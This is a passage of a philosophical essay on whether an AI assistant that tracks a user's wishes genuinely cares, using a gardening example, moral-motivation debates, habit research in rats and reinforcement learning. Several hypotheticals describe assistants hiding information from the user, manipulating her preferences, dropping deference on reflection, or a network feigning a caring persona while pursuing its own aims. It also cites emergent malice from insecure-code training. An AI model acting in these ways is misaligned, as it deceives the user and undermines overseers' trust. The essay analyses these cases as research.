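Schroeder's own theory is much less favorable to B. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he distinguishes three features of wanting something that usually occur together: being disposed to pursue it, enjoying getting it, and being rewarded by getting it. He argues that only the last is essential, a view he later developed with Nomy Arpaly. Reward here means a signal that drives a particular kind of learning, not a treat or a pleasant feeling, and in humans it involves the brain's dopamine system. Roughly, to desire P for its own sake is to be organized so that representing P as true contributes to this signal.

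Separating desire from action is attractive partly because some creatures might want things they can do nothing about. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, beings rooted to the ground that hope for certain kinds of weather but have no disposition to act. Their hopes are hard to explain if desire is a disposition to act, but on Schroeder's theory they might want rain because seeing it acts on them as a reward.

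On a strict reading of this theory, B does not desire that Mara get what she wants. Reinforcement learning also uses a reward signal, but in B's training that signal depends on the grader's score, and B's own representation of whether Mara got her tulips need not help produce it. Once training ends, there is usually no such signal at all, and B can see the tulips come up in May without its weights changing.

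One could instead treat the network and the grader as a single system during training. That system might have desires, but it would desire whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be what Mara wants. Some training methods also use a learned component that predicts future reward and helps compute the learning signal. This brings the source of the signal closer to the network, but developers normally leave this component out of the finished assistant.

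This is a strong way to deny that B cares, but it applies equally to C. On this theory, C has no desires if its weights are fixed and nothing inside it produces a reward signal, however carefully it works out how to get Mara her flowers. I doubt the theory describes what people hope for from an assistant.

 

A person whose reward learning stopped working for an afternoon would presumably still want lunch. Schroeder could reply that the person still has the organization that normally produces the reward signal, whereas a network that has finished training may have no such organization. Even so, the lack of a reward signal wouldn't stop C from draining the bed.

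### What models take from a set of choices

Some evidence suggests that language models learn something shallower from examples than the people who supply them might intend. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that learns from these choices might conclude that the patient wants careful explanations, or merely that the patient wants family doctors.

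The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always prefers, say, an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The value and the style predict these choices equally well. The model then has to predict the user's choice between an informal option that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice. Its prediction shows whether it is following the value or the style.

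Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the models followed the underlying value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Every model scored below chance. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate from 30% to 25%, while explicitly telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

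The 30% figure is the weaker evidence against the models, because the examples don't determine the answer. Someone who has chosen formal language forty times may really like formal language. The 33% figure is stronger evidence, since those instructions removed the ambiguity. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could match options to values accurately when told which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to be inferring which value is behind a series of choices.

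B's training could have contained similar coincidences. If giving Mara what she wanted nearly always coincided with agreeing with her, B might have learned to agree with her. But the benchmark tested what models infer from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights, so it doesn't show what they would learn from long training. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind current ones. Given the result, it would be unwise to assume that training taught B the most meaningful pattern in its examples, but we can't determine from it which pattern B learned.

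### When the assistant asks why

Some alignment researchers worry that even if an assistant's disposition to defer works well, the assistant could lose it once it starts to think about it. Long tasks require an assistant to keep track of why it is doing each step. B is ordering bulbs because it needs them for the flower bed, and it is planting the bed because Mara wants tulips. If it then asks why it does what Mara wants, it may find no reason beyond habit.

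An assistant that reasons well might decide that its real goal is to make people happy, to keep them safe whether they like it or not, or to carry out whatever instructions appear in its input. Each of these goals might fit everything it did in training. It might also consider what its goals would imply if it had far more power, a situation very unlike those it was trained in. People reconsider their values too, but a kind child rarely grows into a cruel adult, perhaps partly because the brain mechanisms behind empathy keep working. A network may have no similar mechanism to keep its values stable.

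Smithies and Weiss imagine the radio man reflecting in much the same way. He asks himself why he keeps turning on radios, notices that he doesn't enjoy it and that it does nobody any good, and concludes that he has no reason to do it. If B's deference is only a habit, B might conclude the same about serving Mara.

The best reply draws on Hume's example of a man who hates pain. Finding that he has no reason for hating it doesn't make him stop. Similarly, B would need some other motive to stop deferring to Mara, and noticing that its deference has no further justification doesn't give it one. The reply is weaker if training also gave B other strong tendencies, such as a drive to finish tasks, because B might, on reflection, put one of those first.

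If B's deference survived, that wouldn't prove that B cares either. The radio man might decide that his behavior is pointless and then turn on the next radio he sees. Whether B wants to keep its deference would be more informative. The radio man would probably welcome a pill that removed his urge, while a father would refuse one that stopped him from caring about his daughter. But this comparison can mislead, because an assistant that cares de dicto about what Mara wants has a reason to take the pill if she wants it to. It would have a reason to object only if it thought she didn't understand what the pill would do, and even then it could tell her and let her decide.

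## The view that reliable tracking has a third explanation

Both sides assume that one standing tendency, whether they call it a desire or a habit, lies behind everything B does for Mara. The assumption is natural because B's behavior changes whenever its beliefs about her wishes change, and something has to connect the two. But moral philosophers have argued since the 1990s about a very similar inference, and several of them think it fails. Their arguments concern people who do what they believe is right, and only some of the parallels with an assistant that does what it believes Mara wants hold.

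### Smith's voter

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith imagines arguing with someone about an election. He starts out believing that he should vote for the libertarians, and wants to. The other person convinces him that his most basic values are mistaken and that he should vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for them and lose his old motivation to vote libertarian. Smith thinks a theory of moral judgment has to explain why motivation follows judgment so reliably.

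Internalists have an easy explanation, since they hold that judging an act to be right is enough to motivate a person, or at least a rational one. Externalists hold that a moral judgment is a belief that might not motivate someone, so they have to add a desire. The voter's old desire to vote libertarian can't be that desire. Smith concludes that externalists must appeal to a desire to do whatever is right, read de dicto. He thinks good people instead care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends, and that someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have made a fetish of morality. Smith borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams says the man has had "one thought too many" if he needs to reflect that morality permits him to save his wife.

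Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, points out that this argument contains two complaints about externalists. The first is that they misdescribe how people change. A friend of Smith's gave up utilitarianism and came to think it was sometimes right to favor his family. Smith finds it plainly false that the friend then wanted to favor them only as a way of doing right. The second is that externalists have a strange idea of what a morally perfect person would be like.

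The internalists' explanation doesn't apply to the garden case. The spiteful gardener showed that believing Mara wants tulips isn't enough to make someone plant them, so something else must move the assistant. If Smith is right that only a de dicto desire could then make its motivation follow its beliefs so reliably, passing a belief-tracking test is good evidence of de dicto caring, at least once we have ruled out habit. Smith's argument, which he meant as an attack on externalists, would then support the claim that B cares. If externalists can explain the tracking in other ways, passing the test is much weaker evidence of caring.

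### Other ways for motivation to follow belief

A person who changes her mind about what is right might already have the desires she needs to act on her new view. In *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, Strandberg (2007) imagines someone who thinks it right not to give money to beggars, because what matters is helping people to look after themselves. She comes to think that what matters is helping people in need, and starts giving. If she had always wanted to help people in need, her new belief only had to connect that desire to the beggars. Strandberg admits that this doesn't cover every case, since people sometimes adopt values they had no leaning toward. Similarly, an assistant could track some of Mara's wishes if training had left it with direct concerns for healthy plants and bright colors, but those concerns wouldn't help if she asked for gray plastic flamingos.

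A belief might also simply cause a new desire. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, thinks that moral beliefs only sometimes do this, and that a person in whom they don't isn't necessarily irrational. James Dreier's "Dispositions and Fetishes" (2000) turns the idea into a model of a whole character. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, describes Dreier's "morally suggestible" person, who is disposed to acquire a direct desire for an act when they come to believe it is right. Dreier compares the new desire to that of someone who really loves avocados and doesn't eat them for the sake of anything else.

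Even if the new desire is still derived from something more general, as one might object, this should worry us only if another desire is its reason and not merely its cause. In an example from Tenenbaum's *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, Larry fell in love with his wife because he was attracted to chess players. The attraction helped cause his love, but he doesn't now want to help her *because* she plays chess.

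Dreier thought he could improve on the suggestible person by giving her a second-order desire, a desire to desire what is right. Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, illustrates this with someone who goes into medicine because they want a rewarding career. To succeed, they have to come to care about relieving patients' suffering. In Dreier's own example, David decides that it is right to stop using chimps in medical research. His second-order desire gives him a direct desire to stop, which then motivates him by itself and can lead to other desires, such as a desire to find substitutes for the chimps. David wants to stop using chimps, and he doesn't want this only so long as it is right.

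Kauppinen finds this artificial, and doubts that anyone without a theory to defend would describe Smith's friend that way. Zhang objects that the model is internalism after all. On Smith's view, a rational person's desires should support one another, and a general desire that explains many particular ones makes them more coherent. A desire to desire what is right would unify the desires to keep promises, treat friends well and avoid hurting people. Zhang concludes that rationality requires this second-order desire, and therefore that a rational person's moral judgments necessarily motivate her, as Smith said.

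I am not convinced that coherence requires so much, because different general desires could unify the same specific desires. An assistant that wanted tulips, dry soil under the lavender and a tidy path might become more coherent by wanting to want what Mara wants, or by wanting a beautiful garden. In any case, Zhang's objection is about which philosophical camp can claim the mechanism. If the mechanism exists, it produces reliable tracking without a first-order desire to do whatever is right.

 

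Kauppinen himself thinks that motivation follows moral judgment by three routes. A feeling can cause both, as when a reader of Peter Singer is moved by an argument and comes to believe that he should maximize everyone's welfare and to want to do so. A rational disposition can link them, if the person fully grasps that she has reason to do what she ought to do. Or a conscientious desire to do right can link them. Kauppinen's example is Frank, who has no moral intuitions and trusts his friend Michael completely. When Michael tells him that it is right to put family first, Frank starts doing so because he wants to do what is right. That description of motivation, which Smith found so implausible, seems correct in Frank's case.

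Frank corresponds to the de dicto carer. The rational disposition has no obvious counterpart in the garden, since rationality doesn't require anyone to want what Mara wants. There would be a common cause if Mara's sigh at the sight of the roses made an assistant believe she is tired of them and, separately, made it start looking for other flowers. Its behavior would match its beliefs in everyday life even though the beliefs weren't producing the behavior. If an experimenter then gave it the same belief by another route, such as a document, it might go on planting roses and so fail a belief-tracking test, despite having tracked Mara's wishes for years.

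### A third reading

There may also be a third reading besides de re and de dicto. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, illustrates it with the sentence "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger". The sentence is true de re if Jules wants a particular burger that happens to be a Big Kahuna, and de dicto if he wants one under that name. But suppose a burger is a Big Kahuna because of its pineapple and hibiscus sauce. Jules once ate one, never learned its name, and now craves any burger with those toppings. The sentence is still true, though he has no particular burger in mind and isn't thinking of Big Kahunas as such. The linguist Janet Fodor first described this third reading.

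Howard suggests that good people may desire what is right in this third way. They want to do acts of a certain kind because of the features that make those acts right, without having to think of them as right. This avoids the fetish and also excludes Kant's shopkeeper, who gives honest change only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper has a de re desire to do something right, but his reason for wanting to do it has nothing to do with what makes it right.

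The parallel with wishes is only partial. Suppose Mara has so far wanted only scented flowers, and an assistant has come to want scented flowers planted. Its wants would match hers as she moved from roses to lavender to sweet peas, and anyone who tested it on those three would think it cared about her wishes. The match would end when she asked for dahlias, most of which have no scent. But while hibiscus sauce helps make a burger a Big Kahuna, scent doesn't make a flower something Mara wants, because only her wanting it does that. For Howard's reading to apply strictly, the assistant would have to be drawn to things because Mara wants them while having no concept of a wish. I doubt Mara would mind the difference between that and de dicto caring.

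### System D

Dreier's example of the suggestible person is easier to apply to the garden. Suppose an assistant, System D, is disposed to form a direct concern for whatever it comes to believe Mara wants. When it learns that she wants tulips, it starts to care that her garden has tulips, and it drains the wet bed because otherwise they would die. D works toward an outcome and changes its methods when they fail, so it is doing more than complying. But it has no standing desire that Mara get her way, and she is the cause of its concern for tulips, as chess was a cause of Larry's love.

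D plants tulips when it believes Mara wants tulips, so it passes the belief-tracking test. We can tell it apart from B and C only by looking at what happens after it has formed the new concern.

Suppose Mara changes her mind and wants lilies instead of tulips. Smith's good voter loses his old motivation when he changes his view, but on Dreier's account David might not, because his desire to stop using chimps no longer depends on the judgment that produced it. If D is like David, it will now care about lilies *and* tulips. It may plant the lilies but look for a corner where the tulips can stay, or put off digging them up. An experimenter could check by telling one copy of the assistant that Mara wanted tulips and now wants lilies, and telling another that she has wanted lilies all along. B would treat the two cases alike, because its action depends only on the wish it currently attributes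 to her. C would too, unless it took the first history as a sign that Mara is fickle. D would be more reluctant to lose the tulips if it had once cared about them.

D might instead drop each concern as soon as it believes that Mara's wish has gone. It would then switch to lilies as cleanly as B and C do, but it could still differ from C *before* she changes her mind. Suppose a lily catalog arrives in the mail, and D expects that Mara will want lilies if she sees it. D cares about tulips now, and the catalog puts them at risk, so D has some reason to hide it. D may also have formed a direct concern that Mara get her mail, which could easily outweigh that reason. C has no such reason to hide the catalog, because Mara can have lilies if she comes to want them.

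This depends on how we read C's rule, which is to maximize P(Mara gets *w* | *a*). If *w* is fixed as tulips once C has inferred it, C ranks actions by how likely they are to produce tulips, and is no different from a D that drops old concerns. For C to care de dicto, *w* has to stand for whatever Mara wants when the flowers come up, even if that is no longer tulips. But then C has an incentive to persuade her to want daisies, which grow almost anywhere, because that could raise the probability that she gets what she wants. D has no such incentive, because changing what she wants wouldn't make tulips more likely to grow.

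| Situation | B | C, caring de dicto | D, keeping old concerns | D, dropping old concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara switches from tulips to lilies | Plants lilies | Plants lilies | Plants lilies, tries to save the tulips | Plants lilies |
| A catalog may make her want lilies | Delivers it if she seems to want her mail | Has no reason to hide it | Has some reason to hide it | Has some reason to hide it |
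| Mara could be persuaded to want daisies | Does whatever she now seems to want | Has some reason to persuade her | Has no reason to persuade her | Has no reason to persuade her |

Someone who accepts Stalnaker's definition of desire might reply that D has a de dicto desire too. D meets the definition as long as Mara's wishes don't change. But when D hides the catalog, or keeps the tulips she no longer likes, its action wouldn't tend to give her what she wants even if all its beliefs were true. So D is a real alternative to C and not just a new name for it.

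An assistant built on Dreier's improved model would have a second-order desire to want whatever Mara wants. If it noticed that it still cared about tulips after she had stopped liking them, it would take a pill to remove that concern. An ordinary D that still cared about tulips might refuse the pill for their sake. But a desire to have the right desires is about oneself. Smith would call it as self-absorbed as the original fetish, and Mara could fairly ask whether an assistant that mainly wants its own motives to match hers is much concerned with her.

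### When nobody is sure what is right

Smith's critics have also defended the desire he called a fetish. Carbonell argues that de dicto and de re motivation can work together, and she compares morality with mere convention. If Americans switched to driving on the left, she would too, without caring about the left for its own sake, and nothing would be wrong with that. But if she hit an animal with her car, we would expect her to care about the animal. Most of what Mara wants in her flower beds is closer to the driving convention. The assistant has no reason to care about tulips except that she wants them, so it is no defect if it cares about them only for that reason. Her health is more like the injured animal, because we would expect the assistant to care about it for more than that reason.

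Bosco makes a similar point with the example of Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. She doesn't seem to have a fetish. A direct love of leafy greens might even serve her worse, since they are high in vitamin K and people who take the drug warfarin are advised to avoid such foods.

De dicto motivation can also lead someone to act when direct concern is absent. Lillehammer describes a woman at a party who is tired of her husband, temporarily indifferent to his feelings, and tempted to have an affair. She refrains because she wants to do what is right. An assistant might similarly have no direct concern for plastic flamingos but install them because Mara wants them.

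The strongest defense concerns uncertainty. Carbonell's example is a voter who wants to do right about the minimum wage but knows that well-meaning economists disagree. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she isn't indifferent, and her general desire to do right leads her to find out more. Aboodi (2016) goes further in *One Thought Too Few*, arguing that some situations *require* de dicto motivation. Simona is a leader who must soon make a decision that turns on whether equality is valuable in itself. She has always believed it is but now has doubts, and the only good time to think them through is tomorrow afternoon, which she must set aside today. Wanting to promote equality gives her no reason to reconsider its value. Curiosity might, but she is more curious about whether states can own property on the moon, which has no bearing on her decision. Only something like a desire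 to make the right choice, whatever that turns out to be, would reliably lead her to think about the right question in time.

The same argument applies to D. Suppose D thinks there is a 60% chance that Mara wants tulips and a 40% chance that she wants lilies, and the bed has room for only one kind. If D forms a concern only when it has a settled belief, it may not care about either. So suppose instead that it cares about both in proportion, with strengths 0.6 and 0.4. By its own concerns, planting tulips now is worth 0.6. If D first finds out what she wants, it has a 60% chance of planting tulips and a 40% chance of planting lilies, which is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. So D does better by its present concerns if it *doesn't* find out, even when finding out takes no time or effort. C does better if it finds out first, because that raises the chance of giving Mara what she wants from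 0.6 to 1.

Training could fix this by rewarding D for finding out what Mara wants, or D could notice that she likes to be consulted and come to care directly about consulting her. With either fix, D might still not know which of its many doubts about her wishes to resolve first. To decide, it would need to weigh how much each mistake would matter to her, and a D that always did this would be hard to distinguish from a de dicto carer.

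Aboodi's later paper, *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, argues that de dicto motivation is less virtuous than an alternative only when it would be better to be moved directly, for instance by attachment to one's spouse, or when it has practical disadvantages. If Mara's toddler reaches for the foxgloves, which are poisonous, the assistant shouldn't have to work out whether Mara wants the child safe. The same assistant could care directly about the child and still leave the choice of flowers entirely to Mara.

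## The view that the contrast does not carry over to trained networks

Defenders and critics of B both rely on a difference between habit and outcome-directed action. Psychologists worked out that difference by studying rats, which get hungry and can learn to dislike a food. B does neither, and the reward that shaped it was a score rather than food. So B may not have the two distinct kinds of behavior that the psychologists' method separates in rats.

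### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks purposeful. It may be pressing because it expects food and wants it, or only because pressing has paid off in that box before. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell:

1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind that had nothing to do with the lever.
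2. They taught one group to dislike the food they had worked for, and another group to dislike the free food.
3. They put the rats back with the lever, which now delivered nothing, and counted the presses.

The experimenters created the dislike by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. The rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. They couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty, because it brought nothing. They had to combine what they already knew about pressing, that it brings this food, with what they already knew about the food, that it is bad. The group that disliked the free food served as a control,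 since those rats had been just as ill.

After much longer training, rats keep pressing for the spoiled food, which psychologists call a habit. In 1985 Dickinson argued that this happens because a well-practiced rat presses so steadily that it no longer sees how pressing more or less changes what it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on how the animal learned it.

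Even in rats, the division isn't always clear. In the experiment by Balleine and colleagues, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Later, rats that had fallen ill right after drinking it performed the second action less often than rats that had fallen ill six hours after, but performed the first just as often. The first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar water again and so could find out that they no longer liked it.

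Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts. In one, students learned to respond to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students they had done so. Extra practice didn't make students any more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist. In another experiment, volunteers pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn, either for one day (about 2,100 presses on average) or for three (about 11,400). They then ate as much as they liked of one snack. Both groups cut back on working for that snack, and the three-day group cut back no less than the one-day group.

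de Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into these failures, since still longer training might have worked. It later did. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a mobile game and found that people who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the most engaged players, who got the most training and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responding in a single session of about an hour, though in one of its experiments the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants.

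People do form habits, but the standard test for them gives inconsistent results, even though experimenters can ask a person whether they still want popcorn. The test is even harder to apply to B. Devaluation makes the food worth less *to the rat*. When Mara stops liking roses, they become worth less to her, but they become worth less to B only if B already cares about what she wants, which is the point in dispute.

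### Stored values and computed values

Machine learning has its own version of the contrast, and it doesn't mention hunger or food. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, a system stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, write the adjustment like this:

*Q*(*a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*a*) + α*r*

Here *Q*(*a*) is the stored value of action *a*, *r* is the reward just received for it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the system learns. Suppose α is 0.5, the value of planting roses starts at 0, and planting them always gives a reward of 1. The stored value rises to 0.5 after the first planting, 0.75 after the second, and 0.875 after the third.

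A *model-based* system instead works out the value when it has to choose, using a model of what its actions lead to:

*Q*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) *V*(*s*)

P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s*, *V*(*s*) is how good that situation is, and Σ means adding up over all situations. If planting roses has a 90% chance of producing roses and otherwise leaves bare earth, and roses are worth 1 and bare earth 0, planting roses is worth 0.9.

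If roses become worthless, the computed value falls to 0 immediately, because *V*(roses) is 0. The stored value stays at 0.875 until the system has planted more roses and earned nothing. The system that uses computed values behaves like the moderately trained rats, and the one that uses stored values behaves like the overtrained rats. Researchers have therefore often treated computed values as the mechanism of outcome-directed action and stored values as the mechanism of habit.

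The match is looser in people. De Wit and colleagues discuss two studies in which people who relied more on computed values adjusted better to devaluation, as expected. But reliance on stored values was unrelated to how well people adjusted. The mobile game study even found, in an exploratory analysis, that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behavior. If stored values don't predict habits in people, it is risky to assume that a network that learned from reward must have formed a habit.

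### The wish as an input

A stored value can depend on more than the action. In machine learning it is common to give a system its goal as one of its inputs, as Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, point out. Suppose B's stored values take the inferred wish as an input, so that they have the form *Q*(*w*, *a*). Training gives a reward of 1 for planting what Mara wants and 0 for planting anything else, and B ends up with these values:

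| Inferred wish | Value of planting roses | Value of planting tulips |
|---|---|---|
| Mara wants roses | 1 | 0 |
| Mara wants tulips | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter now convinces B that Mara has switched to tulips. B reads its values from the second row instead of the first and plants tulips. It therefore passes the belief-tracking test, although its stored numbers have not changed and it has computed nothing about what planting leads to.

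For this version of B, the belief about Mara's wish acts as a cue, like a light above a lever. A rat can learn to press the left lever under a red light and the right lever under a green one. It will switch levers when the light changes, but that doesn't show it is thinking about the food. Similarly, B has stopped planting roses now that they are worthless to Mara, which looks like passing a devaluation test but is more like responding to a change of light.

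A wish that was absent from B's training seems to distinguish B from a system with a model of gardening. If Mara asks for lilies, B's table has no row for them, so nothing in its training favors one action over another. A system with a model of gardening would plant lily bulbs the first time, because its model predicts what grows from them.

Unlike Block's lookup machine, a network uses the same weights for every case, so what it learned about roses and tulips also affects what it does about lilies. It may have learned to assign a high value to planting whatever has the same name as the thing Mara wants. It would then get lilies right on the first attempt without predicting anything.

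It is also possible for a network to learn something that fits both descriptions. Suppose it turns each action into a list of numbers φ(*a*) and each wish into another list *u*(*w*), then multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results:

*Q*(*w*, *a*) = Σ φ<sub>*s*</sub>(*a*) *u*<sub>*s*</sub>(*w*)

Training adjusts both lists so that the totals match the rewards. One way to do this is for φ<sub>*s*</sub>(*a*) to be close to the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s*, and for *u*<sub>*s*</sub>(*w*) to be close to how good *s* is for someone who wants *w*. The network is then computing the model-based formula, even though it got there by adjusting stored values after rewards.

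Someone who found these lists inside B would have to find out what changes φ to tell whether B stores its values or computes them, since the arithmetic wouldn't show it. If φ for planting tulips stays the same after B learns that the bed is waterlogged, B is relying on how plantings turned out in the past. If φ drops, B is predicting how this one will turn out. φ might also drop for wet soil, which came up often in training, but not for a late frost, which never did.

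### Habits that look like plans

The same ambiguity turned up in the two-step task, which many laboratories use to detect planning. In a simplified version, a player chooses between buttons A and B. Button A usually leads to room *a* and button B to room *b*, but one time in five the button leads to the other room. One room pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rooms swap odds every 50 rounds.

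Suppose a player presses A, lands in room *b* by chance, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner will press A again, because pressing A was just rewarded. A planner will switch to B, because B usually leads to room *b*. Researchers therefore treat this kind of switching as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues programmed two artificial players that switch without planning, meaning that neither predicts where a button will lead. One uses the last result as a cue and learns by ordinary model-free updates to press A after a reward in room *a* or no reward in room *b*, and to press B in the other two cases. The other keeps a running estimate of which room is currently the good one, based on where rewards have appeared, and uses a fixed rule to choose a button from that estimate.

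The second player earned about as much as a real planner, and the usual analyses gave nearly the same pattern for both. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting statistical models to 100,000 simulated choices for each player. They expect this to be harder with real subjects, who supply far less data and may mix several strategies. People who play the original version typically make about 200 choices.

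B could work like the second player. Mara's wish is a hidden fact, like the identity of the good room. B would infer the wish from noisy evidence and apply a fixed rule to its conclusion. Akam and colleagues compare such strategies to a commuter's, who once had to plan the route to work but now just notices whether it is rush hour and takes the route that works best at that time. The cue is abstract and the response is a long series of actions, but past reward connected the two, as it does in an ordinary habit. If this is right, a belief about someone else's mind can trigger a habit.

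As a remedy, they also suggest changing which button usually leads to which room. A planner only has to relearn that one fact, but a fixed rule that connects rooms to buttons starts giving wrong answers. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) included such reversals in its task for this reason. Varying Mara's wishes doesn't separate a planner from a fixed rule in this way, because B's actions still lead to the same results as in training.

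### Planning learned from reward

Conversely, training that uses no model can produce a network that behaves like a planner. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) summarizes the best-known example, a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its activity, on many related tasks. A simple model-free method slowly adjusted the network's weights during training. After the weights were fixed, the network could still learn a new task of the same kind within a few tries, because its changing activity had come to work as a second, faster learning procedure.

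An earlier paper on the same idea, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), describes the two-step task in detail. One room gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the room with the better odds changed at random from episode to episode. When a button led to the room it didn't usually lead to, and that room gave a reward, the trained network switched to the other button, as a planner would.

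Another task in that paper had eleven levers and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave a tenth of the best lever's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that lever 2 was best. A random pull among the first ten would have given 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh. The network still learned to pull the eleventh lever first, and then the best lever every time. It gave up some immediate reward to find something out, as an assistant does when it stops to ask Mara a question instead of getting on with the planting.

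Neither result clearly shows that these networks had learned to plan. *Learning to reinforcement learn* itself cites Akam's work as a reason for caution about the two-step result. In the lever task, a network that had memorized ten rules, one for each possible payout, would make the same pulls.

The experiments do undermine the argument that B's deference must be a habit because reward produced it. "Model-free" describes how training changed the weights, not what the trained network does with them. The network could be doing anything from looking up a response to simulating the garden a year ahead.

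Later work has supported parts of this picture. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* reports that a 2023 study found a similar division in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Learning from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections between cells, while learning within a session depended on the cells' ongoing activity. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent in which a clean split between planning and habit can develop without being built in. Disabling one of the agent's networks moved its behavior away from the planning pattern. A trained network can therefore, but need not, contain something like the two systems that psychologists attribute to rats.

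### Finding the habit inside the machine

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe a devaluation experiment for an AI agent that they have designed but not run. They are interested in compulsive behavior in people. They would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent about the change, and test whether each copy still worked for that outcome without feedback.

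If an agent kept working for the worthless outcome, the link from cue to response might be too strong, which is excess habit, or the agent might have learned only weakly which response earns what. The same two explanations are possible for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who keep responding for devalued outcomes more than healthy people do but also know less about which response earned which outcome.

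Schulz and Scheuber think we can't conclude much from an agent's behavior alone, because devaluation tasks are simple and can be solved in many ways. A language model's behavior is even harder to interpret, because its training text includes descriptions of habits, and it might stop or keep responding at the right moments by imitating those descriptions.

The most informative step in their design is to silence the pathway from cue to response. The agent should then stop working for the worthless outcome if excess habit was the problem, but not if it had a weak record of what its responses earn. But this step is possible only in an agent whose habit and goal components can be told apart. Researchers can do something like it with rats because damage to different parts of the brain disrupts habitual and goal-directed behavior separately.

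B may have no such parts. Han and colleagues, for example, built a simulated robot in which a single network produces all movements from an internal variable they call an "intention". When the robot acts from habit, the intention comes from a distribution that ignores the goal, and when it acts toward a goal, the goal shapes the intention. Disabling that network would stop both kinds of behavior. If B is built like this, nobody could remove its habit and check whether any caring was left.

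### The network and the character

Anyone who thinks that B merely plays a character who cares needs to explain how the network and the character are related. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation, developed at Anthropic, in *The Persona Selection Model*. Before a language model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. To predict how a story continues, it needs some model of what the people in the story believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

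Marks and colleagues think that attributing beliefs and goals to the network may be a mistake, but that attributing them to its characters is sensible. If so, the network might only tend to continue the text as the Assistant would, while the Assistant cares about what Mara wants. A skeptic who looks inside the network and a user who talks to the Assistant could then both be right, because they would be describing different things.

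The persona selection model also gives a different account of what training did to B. It predicts that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. The effect went away when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but writing it no longer suggested a malicious character.

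By the same logic, rewarding B for planting what Mara wanted would have strengthened whatever kind of character does that. That character might be a considerate gardener, but it might also be a timid servant or a flatterer, since either would have planted the same tulips.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. On one view they discuss, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those aims. On another, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person living in it. If the first view is right, Mara can't rely on the Assistant's concern for her, because it would last only as long as it suited the network.

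Researchers tested a related question in 2026 with Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wanted to know whether the network predicts what a character called Qwen3 would do, including its mistakes, or acts on that character's values using everything the network knows. They trained it on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. They then asked it questions, sometimes telling it that it was Qwen3 and sometimes that it was Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic.

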